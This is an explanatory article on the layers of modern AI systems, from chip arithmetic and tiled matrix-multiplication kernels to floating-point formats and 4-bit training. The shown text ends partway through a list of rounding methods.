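# How modern AI systems are built, from matrix multiplication to generated text

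## What are the abstraction layers of an AI system?

A modern AI system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the programming assistant Codex, is a computer program with a neural network at its centre. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers. Its developers set those numbers by running an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the network does well on many examples. The best-known networks are large language models, which take in text and produce text. The network runs on chips that multiply and add, using libraries of mathematical routines for those chips. Software around the network prepares the text and carries out actions. Engineers divide such a system into abstraction layers, which are parts that other people can use through a stated interface without knowing how the parts below them work.

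### Interfaces in ordinary software

A programmer who wants a list of names in order can write `sorted(names)` in the language Python and get the ordered list back. The function's interface consists of its name, what it accepts and what it returns, and leaves out the sorting method and the chip. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) explains how a sorting function in C++, another language, becomes machine code. A program called a compiler turns the function into assembly, a list of elementary steps for one family of processors, and an assembler then turns the assembly into machine code. One step might copy a value from memory into a register, a storage slot inside the processor, and another might compare two values. The programmer can call the function without reading the assembly or the machine code.

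This arrangement lets people change a lower layer without rewriting the code above it. Python 3.11, released in October 2022, sorts lists with Powersort, a method invented by the computer scientist Sebastian Wild (University of Liverpool, *Liverpool computer scientists improve Python sorting function*, 2022). Programmers could keep using `sorted` as before.

Mankowitz and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, worked at a lower layer. They trained a program, AlphaDev, to build short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and rewarded it for correct output and speed. Its routine for sorting three elements used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human one, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46. One saving comes from sorting three values, A, B and C, when an earlier step has already put B and C in order. The smallest of the three is then the smaller of A and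 B, so the routine can skip an instruction. These routines are now in a standard C++ library with several million users, who call the same sorting function as before.

A programming textbook on the Source Academy website calls the lines between such levels "abstraction barriers" and illustrates them with a small package for fractions. Programs that add or multiply fractions use only a handful of functions. The package's author can have 6/8 reduced to 3/4 when the fraction is built or later, when another function reads the numerator. The programs above the barrier work either way. They cannot rely on anything the interface leaves out, such as how long the work takes, and this is one way a problem in a low layer can still affect the people above it.

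### The vocabulary of the stack

The AI stack handles nearly everything as arrays of numbers. A vector is a list of numbers, a matrix is a rectangular table of them, and "tensor" is the general word for an array with any number of dimensions. Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* gives the example of fifty colour pictures, each 32 pixels by 24, which form a tensor of 50 × 3 × 24 × 32 = 115,200 numbers. The 3 stands for the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

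Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what a network computes. They are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes afresh for each input. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network to its output.

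Fleuret writes a network as f(x; w), where f is a piece of code, x is the input and w is the weights. Training is the search for a w that produces good outputs on a collection of examples, and a single number, the loss, measures how far the outputs fall short. Inference means running the trained network, with w fixed and each user supplying a new x. When somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model behind the chatbot is doing inference.

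### The layers from the bottom up

The table uses two more terms. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. A gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training software computes it by backpropagation and uses it to determine which way to move each weight.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it passes on | Who or what writes it |
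|---|---|---|---|
| Chip arithmetic | Numbers in binary form, and instructions | Products and sums | Chip designers |
| Tensor operations and kernels | Arrays of numbers, and the name of an operation | A new array | Programmers of kernels and libraries, with the help of compilers |
| Network architecture | Tokens and weights | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Researchers, who design the network's structure |
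| Gradient-based learning | The scores, the correct tokens and the current weights | Slightly different weights | Researchers write the procedure; the procedure changes the weights |
| Training stages | Large collections of text, worked examples, human ratings, problems with checkable answers | A file of finished weights | Developers and data workers choose the material; optimisation fills the file |
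| Generation | The finished weights and a sequence of tokens | Further tokens, one after another | Engineers of serving software |
| Surrounding software | A user's request, files, results from tools | A prompt for the model; text and actions for the user | Product engineers, with instructions from users |

Specialists also use "layer" for a row of units inside a neural network. A language model repeats a larger structure many times, and calling it a "block" avoids confusing the two meanings of "layer".

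The tensor is this stack's closest equivalent to the sorting function's interface. According to Fleuret, the designers of chips, drivers, libraries and models all know that the data will take the form of tensors, and can design for that. The layers are less separate than in the sorting example, however. Fleuret also observes that the technical limits of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, force researchers to weigh a new method's mathematical merits against how well it runs. A mathematically promising architecture that ran slowly on a GPU would have poor prospects, so the layers in the bottom rows of the table influence what researchers put in the third.

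### One prompt on its way through

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles a request, using an example that shows most of the layers. A programmer types an instruction to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex is the harness, the software surrounding the model. It combines the programmer's instruction with a set of standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on file permissions and the name of the current folder, and sends them all to a server. The server arranges these items into one prompt and converts it into tokens. The network turns the tokens into vectors and passes them through a series of blocks. Most of the computation in each block is matrix multiplication, which the software runs by calling kernels that spread it over the thousands of parallel units on a GPU. After the last block, the network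 outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The generation software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again for the next, while other code turns the growing output back into text. In this example, the model first outputs a request to run a command that displays the README file. Codex runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and sends everything to the server again. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the programmer, for example that it has added the diagram.

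The harness never handles tokens directly. Bolin points out that the server's interface usually accepts and returns text, which hides the translation to and from tokens. The harness's developers can therefore ignore how that translation works, but they still have to account for how many tokens it produces, because every model has a maximum number it can handle in one call. Codex includes code that shortens long conversations before they reach that limit.

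### Training and serving

That journey did not involve two rows of the table, gradient-based learning and the training stages. The table's single column combines two stacks, one for training and one for serving, which share their lower layers. Both rely on chip arithmetic, kernels and the same network architecture. Above these layers, training software repeatedly computes a loss and changes the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Serving software loads the trained weights and produces replies.

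The two stacks share the weights, which training software saves to a file (often several, because of the size) and serving software reads. Backpropagation does not run while the model generates a reply, so nothing the user types changes the weights at that moment. A chatbot can appear to learn during a conversation because the harness keeps a record of it. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each time the user sends a message, the input to the model contains the new message along with the earlier messages and tool calls.

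A user's words may still affect the weights later. Developers often gather feedback after release and use it to improve the system, in many cases through further training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That training is a separate run of the training stack and produces a new set of weights. Training can also depend on generation. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. The model has to generate those outputs first, so this kind of training run contains a working copy of the generation layer.

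Because the weights are a file, their owner can share them. When a company releases an "open-weight" model, others can download the parameters and build their own serving stack around them. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to the company's servers. The weights are only part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system: GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

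### Designed parts and learned parts

The last column of the table shows the main difference from ordinary software. People designed the chips, the kernels, the architecture, the training procedure, the generation software and the harness, but an optimisation process found the contents of the weights. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its researchers design the rules of training, but not the particular behaviours that result.

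Developers accept this because for many tasks nobody can write the rules. *DL Primer*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the example of recognising human activities. A first rule might class any movement slower than four miles an hour as walking. But some people vary their speed, or are halfway between a walk and a run, and each case needs another rule. It is much easier to collect examples labelled with the right answers and let an optimisation process find numbers that fit them.

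In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, compared training a neural network to compiling a program. In ordinary programming, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a file that the machine can run. With neural networks, he argued, the source code consists of the dataset and the architecture, and training "compiles" them into the finished network. The comparison helps explain why, when a network fails on a rare case, developers add more examples of that case and train again instead of editing the weights directly.

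Comparing training to compiling is misleading in one respect. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, while training only reduces the loss on the training examples. Fleuret describes how a network can do very well on those examples and poorly on new inputs, which is called overfitting.

Whether anybody can check a part of the stack against a specification matters more than who or what wrote it. AlphaDev's sorting routines seem hard to classify, since they came out of an optimisation process, as weights do, but sit in a layer that people supposedly wrote. They can still be checked. An engineer can read 17 instructions, and because sorting has an exact definition, Mankowitz and colleagues could test a routine for three elements on every possible order of the three. OpenAI counts the weights of current networks in billions, and there is no comparable definition of a good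 reply to an arbitrary question. The weights are therefore the only part of the stack that nobody can fully check against a specification.

*What's Software 3.0?* (2025), an account of a talk by Karpathy, reports that he later added plain-language prompts as a third way to program, after written code and trained networks. A prompt changes what the system does without changing the code or the weights. In f(x; w), the user programs by choosing x.

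The weights themselves also have no designed interfaces between them. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, contrasts this with the underlying computer, where engineers deliberately made each level independent, so that people who worked on transistors hardly had to think about video games. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the overall result, and has no step that could replace one part with another that has the same interface. *Software 2.0* lists much the same property as an advantage of neural networks, since developers can join two separately trained networks and then train the combination as a whole. The lack of interfaces makes a network's behaviour harder to explain, though perhaps not impossible. The neuroscientist reports that the methods of brain research, such as switching off single units or looking for units that respond to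 one thing, find more recognisable parts in trained networks than in a microprocessor.

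## Why does so much of the work reduce to matrix multiplication?

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, mostly by computing weighted sums. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. This sum is called the dot product of the lists (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 2). A large weight makes its input count for more, and a negative weight makes a positive input lower the sum.

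### From dot products to matrix products

A dot product yields a single number, and a network needs many such numbers from the same inputs, each computed with its own list of weights. These lists can form the rows of a matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the input vector takes the dot product of each row with the input.

A small network can be worked out by hand. Suppose its input is x = (1, 2) and its first matrix, W, has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (-1, 1). The first row gives 1, as above, and the second gives -1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1, so Wx = (1, 1). Baseten's *Neural Networks*, a chapter for engineers who run models, explains that many real networks also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each sum. The network in this example has no biases.

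For a second input, (2, 1), the same two rows give 1.25 and -1. The software can put the two inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix and multiply W by that matrix, instead of multiplying twice. Each column of the result is the output for one input. In general, an m-by-k matrix times a k-by-n matrix gives an m-by-n matrix, and each entry is the dot product of a row of the first with a column of the second.

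In a language model, the columns might come from the tokens of one long prompt or from several users' requests. Fleuret explains that processing them as a batch saves time because a chip has to move the weights close to its arithmetic units before using them, and it can do this once per batch instead of once per input. A GPU processes a batch that fits in its memory almost as fast as it processes a single input.

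Most of the computationally heavy steps in a language model are matrix multiplications. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal for memory chips that also compute, lists eight kinds of matrix product in a typical model, the last of which produces the logits, the raw scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. Six of the eight multiply activations by weights. The other two multiply activations by each other and belong to attention, the operation that carries information between tokens. The standard operation in image networks, convolution, slides a small grid of weights across a picture. Software can rewrite it as a matrix product, as Karami, Kao and Kwon (2024) point out in *Understanding the Performance Horizon of the Latest ML Workloads with NonGEMM Workloads*.

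### Why the network needs a non-linear step

The small network has a second matrix, U, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), one for each token in a vocabulary of three. If the network applied U directly after W, a single matrix could replace both, because U(Wx) = (UW)x. Here UW has the rows (0.5, 0.25), (-1, 1) and (0, 0). A single matrix could likewise replace any number of matrices applied one after another, so adding more would not expand what the network could compute.

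Developers prevent this by putting a non-linear function, called an activation function, between the matrices. The small network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For x = (1, 2), the hidden values (the numbers between the two matrices) are both positive, so ReLU leaves them at (1, 1), and U turns them into the logits (1, 1, 0). For x = (2, 1), ReLU changes the hidden values from (1.25, -1) to (1.25, 0), and the logits are (1.25, 0, 0).

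No single matrix could do this, because a matrix's output for the sum of two inputs always equals the sum of its outputs for each input. The two inputs here add up to (3, 3), for which the network gives (2.25, 0, 0), but its separate outputs add up to (2.25, 1, 0).

When both hidden values are positive before ReLU, the network behaves exactly like UW. When only the first is positive, it behaves like U multiplied by a copy of W with zeros in the second row. So the input in effect determines which matrix the network applies. Two hidden values allow up to four such matrices, and twenty allow up to about a million.

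According to Baseten, ReLU is one of dozens of activation functions, most of which push negative values to zero or close to it and leave positive values largely unchanged.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so they need one more step before they can serve as probabilities. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

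probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ), where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For the logits (1, 1, 0), the exponentials are 2.718, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 6.437. The probabilities are about (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). This completes the forward pass, which consists of a matrix product, ReLU, another matrix product and softmax.

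The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.718 times as likely. Fleuret considers "softargmax" a more accurate name than "softmax", since the function is a softened way of finding the position of the largest logit. Language models also use softmax inside attention, where it affects their running time.

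### Counting the operations

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix gives a matrix with m × n entries. Each entry is a dot product of length k, which takes k multiplications and, if the running total starts from zero, k additions. The whole product therefore takes 2mnk operations. In the small network, with one input at a time, W takes 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 operations and U takes 2 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 12, for a total of 20 operations with 10 weights.

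The ratio of two operations per weight holds at any size, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for each input. Engineers therefore estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, uses roughly 16 billion operations per token.

The same count shows why matrix products make up most of the work in large networks. In the small network, ReLU takes two comparisons, and softmax takes three exponentials, two additions and three divisions. Those ten operations are half as many as the matrices need. But a square matrix with 1,024 rows takes about 2.1 million operations per input, while ReLU on its 1,024 outputs takes 1,024. Doubling the width quadruples the matrix operations but only doubles the ReLU operations.

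The rule omits steps that have no weight matrix, such as activation functions, softmax and normalisation, which rescales activations to keep them in a steady range. *RPEG* (2026), which covers the cost of training reasoning models, accounts for these steps separately. The rule also omits the multiplication of activations by other activations in attention, which grows with the length of the text. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate, gives a formula for this work in larger Llama 3 models. Applied to Llama 3 8B, which has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives about 4.3 billion operations for a token that attends to 8,192 positions, which adds about a quarter to the 16 billion.

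In other cases the rule overestimates the work. A model looks up each token's starting vector in a table, so it does not multiply by every weight in that table. Mixture-of-experts models skip many more weights because they divide part of each block into many smaller networks, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) describes how such a block replaces one large matrix product with a separate, smaller one for each expert. For these models, the rule applies only to the weights a token uses, which may be a small part of the total.

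### Shares of arithmetic and shares of time

An operation count is also a poor guide to running time. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) predicts the running time of a matrix product from the three sizes m, n and k, but has to add terms for memory traffic and for how much of the chip is busy.

Matrix multiplication's share of the arithmetic can be much larger than its share of the running time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the forward and backward passes of one block of BERT-large, an early language model, on NVIDIA's V100 GPU. Matrix products made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but took only 61.0% of the time. Softmax and normalisation made up 0.17% of the arithmetic and took 25.5% of the time, so each of their operations took, on average, roughly 250 times as long as one in a matrix product. The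 remaining steps, which treat each number separately, made up 0.03% of the arithmetic and took 13.5% of the time. Softmax, normalisation and these remaining steps do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the chip spends most of their running time moving data.

Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers*, found a similar mismatch on a newer chip, the H100, running another old model, GPT-2. With an input of 8,192 tokens, matrix products were 99.43% of the operations. Softmax was only 0.56% of the operations but took 22% of the time. The researchers ran the parts of attention as separate kernels to time each step cleanly, and they acknowledge that the usual practice of combining them into one kernel makes the mismatch considerably smaller. Some mismatch remains because the H100's matrix units can do 256 multiply-and-add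 steps in the time the chip takes to compute one exponential.

Several measurements of current models report only the share of time spent on matrix multiplication. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) timed the training of Llama 3 8B on eight AMD GPUs. In *PipeWeave*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it read prompts and generated replies on four NVIDIA GPUs. *DECA* (2025) reports measurements for Llama 2 70B on server CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) reports them for BERT-large.

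| Measurement | Processor | Time in matrix products |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues: BERT-large, training | GPU (V100) | 61.0% |
| Kurzynski and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, training | GPUs (MI300X) | about 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B, reading the prompt | GPUs (A100) | 72.70% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B, generating | GPUs (A100) | 65.05% |
| *DECA*: Llama 2 70B, generating | Server CPU | 85.9–97.5% |
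| *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs*: BERT-large, inference | Server CPUs | 87–89% |

The first two rows don't measure quite the same thing, although their figures are almost identical. Ivanov and colleagues included the matrix products inside attention in their 61.0%. Kurzynski and colleagues counted attention separately, so the full share for matrix multiplication in their runs must be above 60%. Zhang and colleagues also listed attention separately, at 8.22% of the time for reading the prompt and 17.78% for generating. Exchanging results between their four GPUs took another 12.10% and 5.76%, a step that a single chip would not need. The BERT-large figure for CPUs overstates the share, because it includes some additions and activation functions that the software runs together with the matrix products.

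Even so, the difference between the CPU and GPU rows is too large to come from bookkeeping. GPUs speed up matrix products far more than other operations. Suppose a CPU spends 83 seconds on matrix products and 17 on everything else. If a chip made only the matrix products ten times faster, they would take 8.3 seconds, and everything else would be two-thirds of the total. Karami and colleagues measured this effect, known as Amdahl's law, across a collection of popular image and language models. Adding a GPU raised the average share of time outside matrix products from 17.2% to 42.3%.

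The shares will keep shifting as chips change. *FlashAttention-4*, which describes a faster attention kernel, reports that matrix throughput rose from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations per second between NVIDIA's H100 and its successor, the B200, while the number of units for exponentials stayed the same. Compared with the B200's generation, NVIDIA's later Rubin chip doubles matrix throughput per clock cycle and computes exponentials two to four times as fast, depending on the number format, according to company figures cited in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026).

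Another option is to change the slow function. Mickeler and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a curve that an optical device produces naturally, and trained a small GPT-2 in simulation. Its loss on unseen text was 3.522, compared with 3.513 for ordinary softmax. The method is not yet practical, because the noise they measured in the real device at full speed would have ruined the model. But the simulation result suggests that attention can tolerate a fair amount of change in the shape of its non-linear function.

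### What the matrix product leaves open

Matrix products suit parallel hardware because a chip can compute any entry without waiting for the others. Softmax is harder to parallelize because the chip must add up all the exponentials before it can finish any probability. Karami and colleagues note that a matrix product is a set of simple nested loops, which programmers can reorder, cut into tiles and spread across many units. A developer who wants a bigger network can enlarge the matrices or repeat more blocks and still use the same kinds of kernel. This makes it much easier to scale up models, and larger models, trained with more data and computing power, have generally performed better.

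The sizes of the matrices and the number of operations don't determine which function the network computes. With the input (2, 1), the small network gives the first token a probability of 0.636 and each of the others 0.182. If the first and third rows of U are swapped, the third token gets 0.636 instead, though the matrices are the same size and the chip still performs 20 operations.

A network with random weights does as much arithmetic per token as a trained one of the same design. Performance engineers take advantage of this. Kurzynski and colleagues ran their training measurements on a synthesised dataset because they wanted to know how fast the chips worked and didn't need a useful model.

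## How do chips carry out the multiplications, and with what precision?

In PyTorch, a Python framework for building neural networks, the line `torch.mm(A, B)` multiplies matrix A by matrix B. The line appears in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay by the AI company Thinking Machines on why identical prompts can get different replies. Lower-level software selects the kernel (the program that runs on the chip) and the order of the additions. Those choices affect how long the multiplication takes and, because chips round their results, can slightly change the answer.

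### From a line of Python to the matrix units

Suppose A and B are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, already in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. To multiply them, PyTorch passes their sizes to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines. cuBLAS can do the same multiplication in many ways, and according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, it uses a built-in rule of thumb to choose the one that should run fastest for those sizes.

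Kernel programmers often write in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++. A compiler translates their code into PTX, an assembly language for NVIDIA's GPUs, and then into machine code. This usually happens in advance, so a library like cuBLAS can supply kernels that are ready to run.

The kernel starts many groups of threads on the GPU, and each group computes one rectangular piece, or tile, of the result. With tiles of 256 by 128 numbers, this product needs 16 × 32 = 512 groups. The groups run on the GPU's multiprocessors, each of which has its own arithmetic units and a small, fast memory.

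Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, do most of the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a running total. NVIDIA's *Developing CUDA Kernels to Push Tensor Cores to the Absolute Limit* explains that on the A100, a GPU from 2020, 32 threads together hold the numbers for such an instruction. Thinking Machines mentions one instruction, for a newer chip, that multiplies a 64-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-128 matrix, which takes 131,072 multiply-and-add steps. The single line of Python would need 524,288 of these instructions.

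### Tiling

The simplest kernel would compute each number in the result separately, fetching a row of A and a column of B from the GPU's main memory every time. Each of the 16.8 million results would need 8,192 numbers, so the chip would move about 275 gigabytes in total. A and B together take up only 67 megabytes, but the chip would fetch every number in them 4,096 times.

Tiling avoids most of this traffic. Computing four results together from two rows of A and two columns of B takes half as many fetches as computing them one by one. Larger tiles save more. With a tile of 256 by 128 results, a group of threads uses each number it fetches from A 128 times and each number from B 256 times, and the total traffic falls to about 1.6 gigabytes.

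The 256 rows and 128 columns are too long to fit into a multiprocessor's fast memory, so the kernel works through them in slices. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* describes the usual procedure:

1. The group of threads copies a slice of A and the matching slice of B from main memory into the multiprocessor's shared memory.
2. Smaller groups of threads copy pieces of these slices into registers.
3. The tensor cores multiply the pieces and add the products to running totals, which stay in registers.
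4. The kernel moves on to the next slice, and when it reaches the end of the rows, it writes the finished tile to main memory.

To save time, the kernel loads the next slice while the tensor cores are still working on the current one. It can also apply a simple function such as ReLU to the results before writing them to memory, so they don't have to be read back in for that step. Neighbouring tiles use some of the same rows or columns, so kernels often compute them at about the same time, while the data is likely to be in a cache that the whole chip shares.

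Some matrix sizes divide badly into tiles. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors and can compute 108 tiles of 256 by 128 at once. In one of NVIDIA's tests, widening a matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raised the number of tiles from 108 to 117. The GPU had to compute the last nine in a second round, which roughly doubled the running time. Someone who only calls `torch.mm` can't see why the multiplication slowed down.

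Fast kernels are hard to write. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* starts with a simple kernel and improves it step by step until it reaches, at best, about 95% of the speed of cuBLAS. AI agents now do some of this work. In *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents write a detailed plan of which threads do what and where the data goes. A compiler checks the plan for mistakes, such as threads that don't wait for each other properly, and then translates it into CUDA and PTX.

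Ye and colleagues tested this on a clustering task that consists largely of a matrix product. In three runs with the compiler's help, the best kernels had a median speed of 1.144 times that of an existing tuned kernel, with a range of 1.041 to 1.205. In three runs with the same budget, agents that wrote CUDA and PTX directly reached a median of 0.928, with a range of 0.852 to 1.151. An advantage from the compiler is plausible, but the ranges overlap and three runs each are few.

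### Operations per byte

A chip can be short of arithmetic capacity or of memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can move data to and from main memory. To find out which of them limits a particular matrix product, engineers work out its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. With 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, reading an m-by-k matrix and a k-by-n matrix once and writing their product once moves 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes. The product takes 2mnk operations, so its intensity is

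mnk / (mk + kn + mn).

When a chip multiplies two 4096-by-4096 matrices, it does about 1,365 operations for each byte moved to or from memory. When it multiplies a 4096-by-4096 matrix by a single vector, it does just under 1, because it reads two bytes for each weight and does only two operations with it.

NVIDIA's specification for its Rubin GPU lists 4 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, a ratio of about 208 operations per byte. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives the bandwidth at launch as 22 terabytes per second, which would make the ratio about 182.

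At these peak rates, the product of the two large matrices needs 34 microseconds of arithmetic and 5 microseconds of memory traffic, so arithmetic limits the speed. The product with a single vector needs 0.008 microseconds of arithmetic and 1.7 microseconds of memory traffic, so the tensor cores would be idle about 99.5% of the time. NVIDIA calls this kind of comparison a simplified rule of thumb because it leaves out caches and other details, but the gap here is too large for those details to change which resource is the limit.

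When a language model writes a reply for one user, it processes one new token at a time, so the chip multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector. This leaves nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. If the chip had 232 vectors to process together, it would perform 208 operations for each byte it moved, and the multiplication would take only about 11% longer than with one vector. Companies that serve models therefore combine many users' requests into batches. They can also store the weights in fewer bits so that the chip has fewer bytes to move.

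### Floating-point numbers

Chips store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. In a decimal example from Thinking Machines, each number has three digits and an exponent, so 3,450 is 3.45 × 10³. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only three digits fit, so the result is rounded to 1.25 × 10³, or 1,250. Chips do the same in binary. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine how close together neighbouring numbers are.

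The table's 16-bit figures come from *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and its speeds come from NVIDIA's Rubin specification. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) defines NVFP4, the company's 4-bit format. Every format also has one sign bit.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Range of positive numbers | Next number above 1 | Peak speed on a Rubin GPU (quadrillion operations per second) |
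|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 | 0.13 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁴ | 1.00098 | 4 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 0.016 to 448 | 1.125 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 to 6, before scaling | 1.5, before scaling | 35 |

The first four formats can also hold some numbers below the stated range, with less precision.

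FP16 is more precise than BF16, but its narrow range causes problems in training, where gradients can be tiny. A gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero in FP16. Training software can prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large number, such as 65,536, before it computes the gradients. The gradient then becomes about 0.00066, which FP16 can store, and the software divides it by 65,536 before changing the weights. If the multiplier is too large, other gradients exceed FP16's maximum, so the software has to check for this on every chip in the training run and use the same multiplier on all of them. BF16 has the same range as FP32, which makes this procedure unnecessary. Qi and colleagues give this as the reason BF16 became standard, but they recommend FP16 for reinforcement learning because BF16's coarser rounding can destabilise it.

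A 4-bit number on its own can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. NVFP4 makes such numbers usable by giving each block of 16 a shared scale, stored in FP8, and adding one FP32 scale for the whole tensor. Each number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the FP8 scale.

The first matrix of the small network from the previous section contains the weights 0.5, 0.25, -1 and 1. If these share a block, the software multiplies them by 6, so that the largest becomes 6, the largest 4-bit number. The results are 3, 1.5, -6 and 6, which the 4-bit format can all represent exactly. If training then raises the 0.25 to 0.28, multiplying by 6 gives 1.68, which rounds to 1.5, and dividing by 6 gives 0.25 again. Any weight between about 0.21 and 0.29 would end up as 0.25. Training software therefore keeps a main copy of the weights in FP32, where small changes can add up,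 and makes a 4-bit copy for the multiplications.

### Why the order of additions matters

With floating-point numbers, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), as it always does in exact arithmetic. Thinking Machines gives the example of `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20`, which Python evaluates as 0, while `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1 (1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros). Python uses 64 bits for such numbers, but near 1e20 neighbouring values are still 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect. If the subtraction comes first, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

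Thinking Machines also added eight numbers, four positive and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Each entry in the product of two 4096-by-4096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms, and different kernels add them in different orders. When a result has too few tiles to use the whole chip, a kernel may divide each sum among several groups of threads, then combine their partial totals. Tensor-core instructions of different sizes can also add their terms in different orders.

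The choice of kernel depends on the sizes of the matrices, so the number of inputs in a batch can affect the result for each of them. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first on its own and then together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. That is small relative to the running totals in these sums, which can reach about a billion, but exact arithmetic would give no difference. Repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, so the difference isn't due to chance. In a language model, such small differences occasionally change a reply.

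Tensor cores limit the rounding errors in long sums by keeping the running totals in a more precise format than the inputs. With NVFP4 inputs, the totals are in FP32.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

On a Rubin GPU, NVFP4 has twice the peak speed of FP8 and almost nine times that of BF16. To test whether a large model could learn at such low precision, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, and trained the same design in FP8 for comparison. The model combines attention with Mamba-2, another way of carrying information between tokens.

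Only part of the training used 4-bit numbers. The researchers kept 16% of the model's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a weight matrix, in BF16. Most of these layers were near the end of the network. Softmax, normalisation, the products of activations inside attention, the table of starting vectors for the tokens and the final step that produces the logits also stayed in BF16 or FP32. The main copy of the weights and the gradients used to update it were in FP32. When the researchers used NVFP4 for every linear layer, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and the model failed to learn.

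They also needed several methods to control rounding errors:

- **Random rounding of gradients.** Ordinary rounding always turns 2.25 into 2, and such errors can add up over a long run. Stochastic rounding instead turns it into 3 a quarter of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the average is correct. Using this method on weights or activations made training diverge in a smaller model, probably because it causes larger individual errors.
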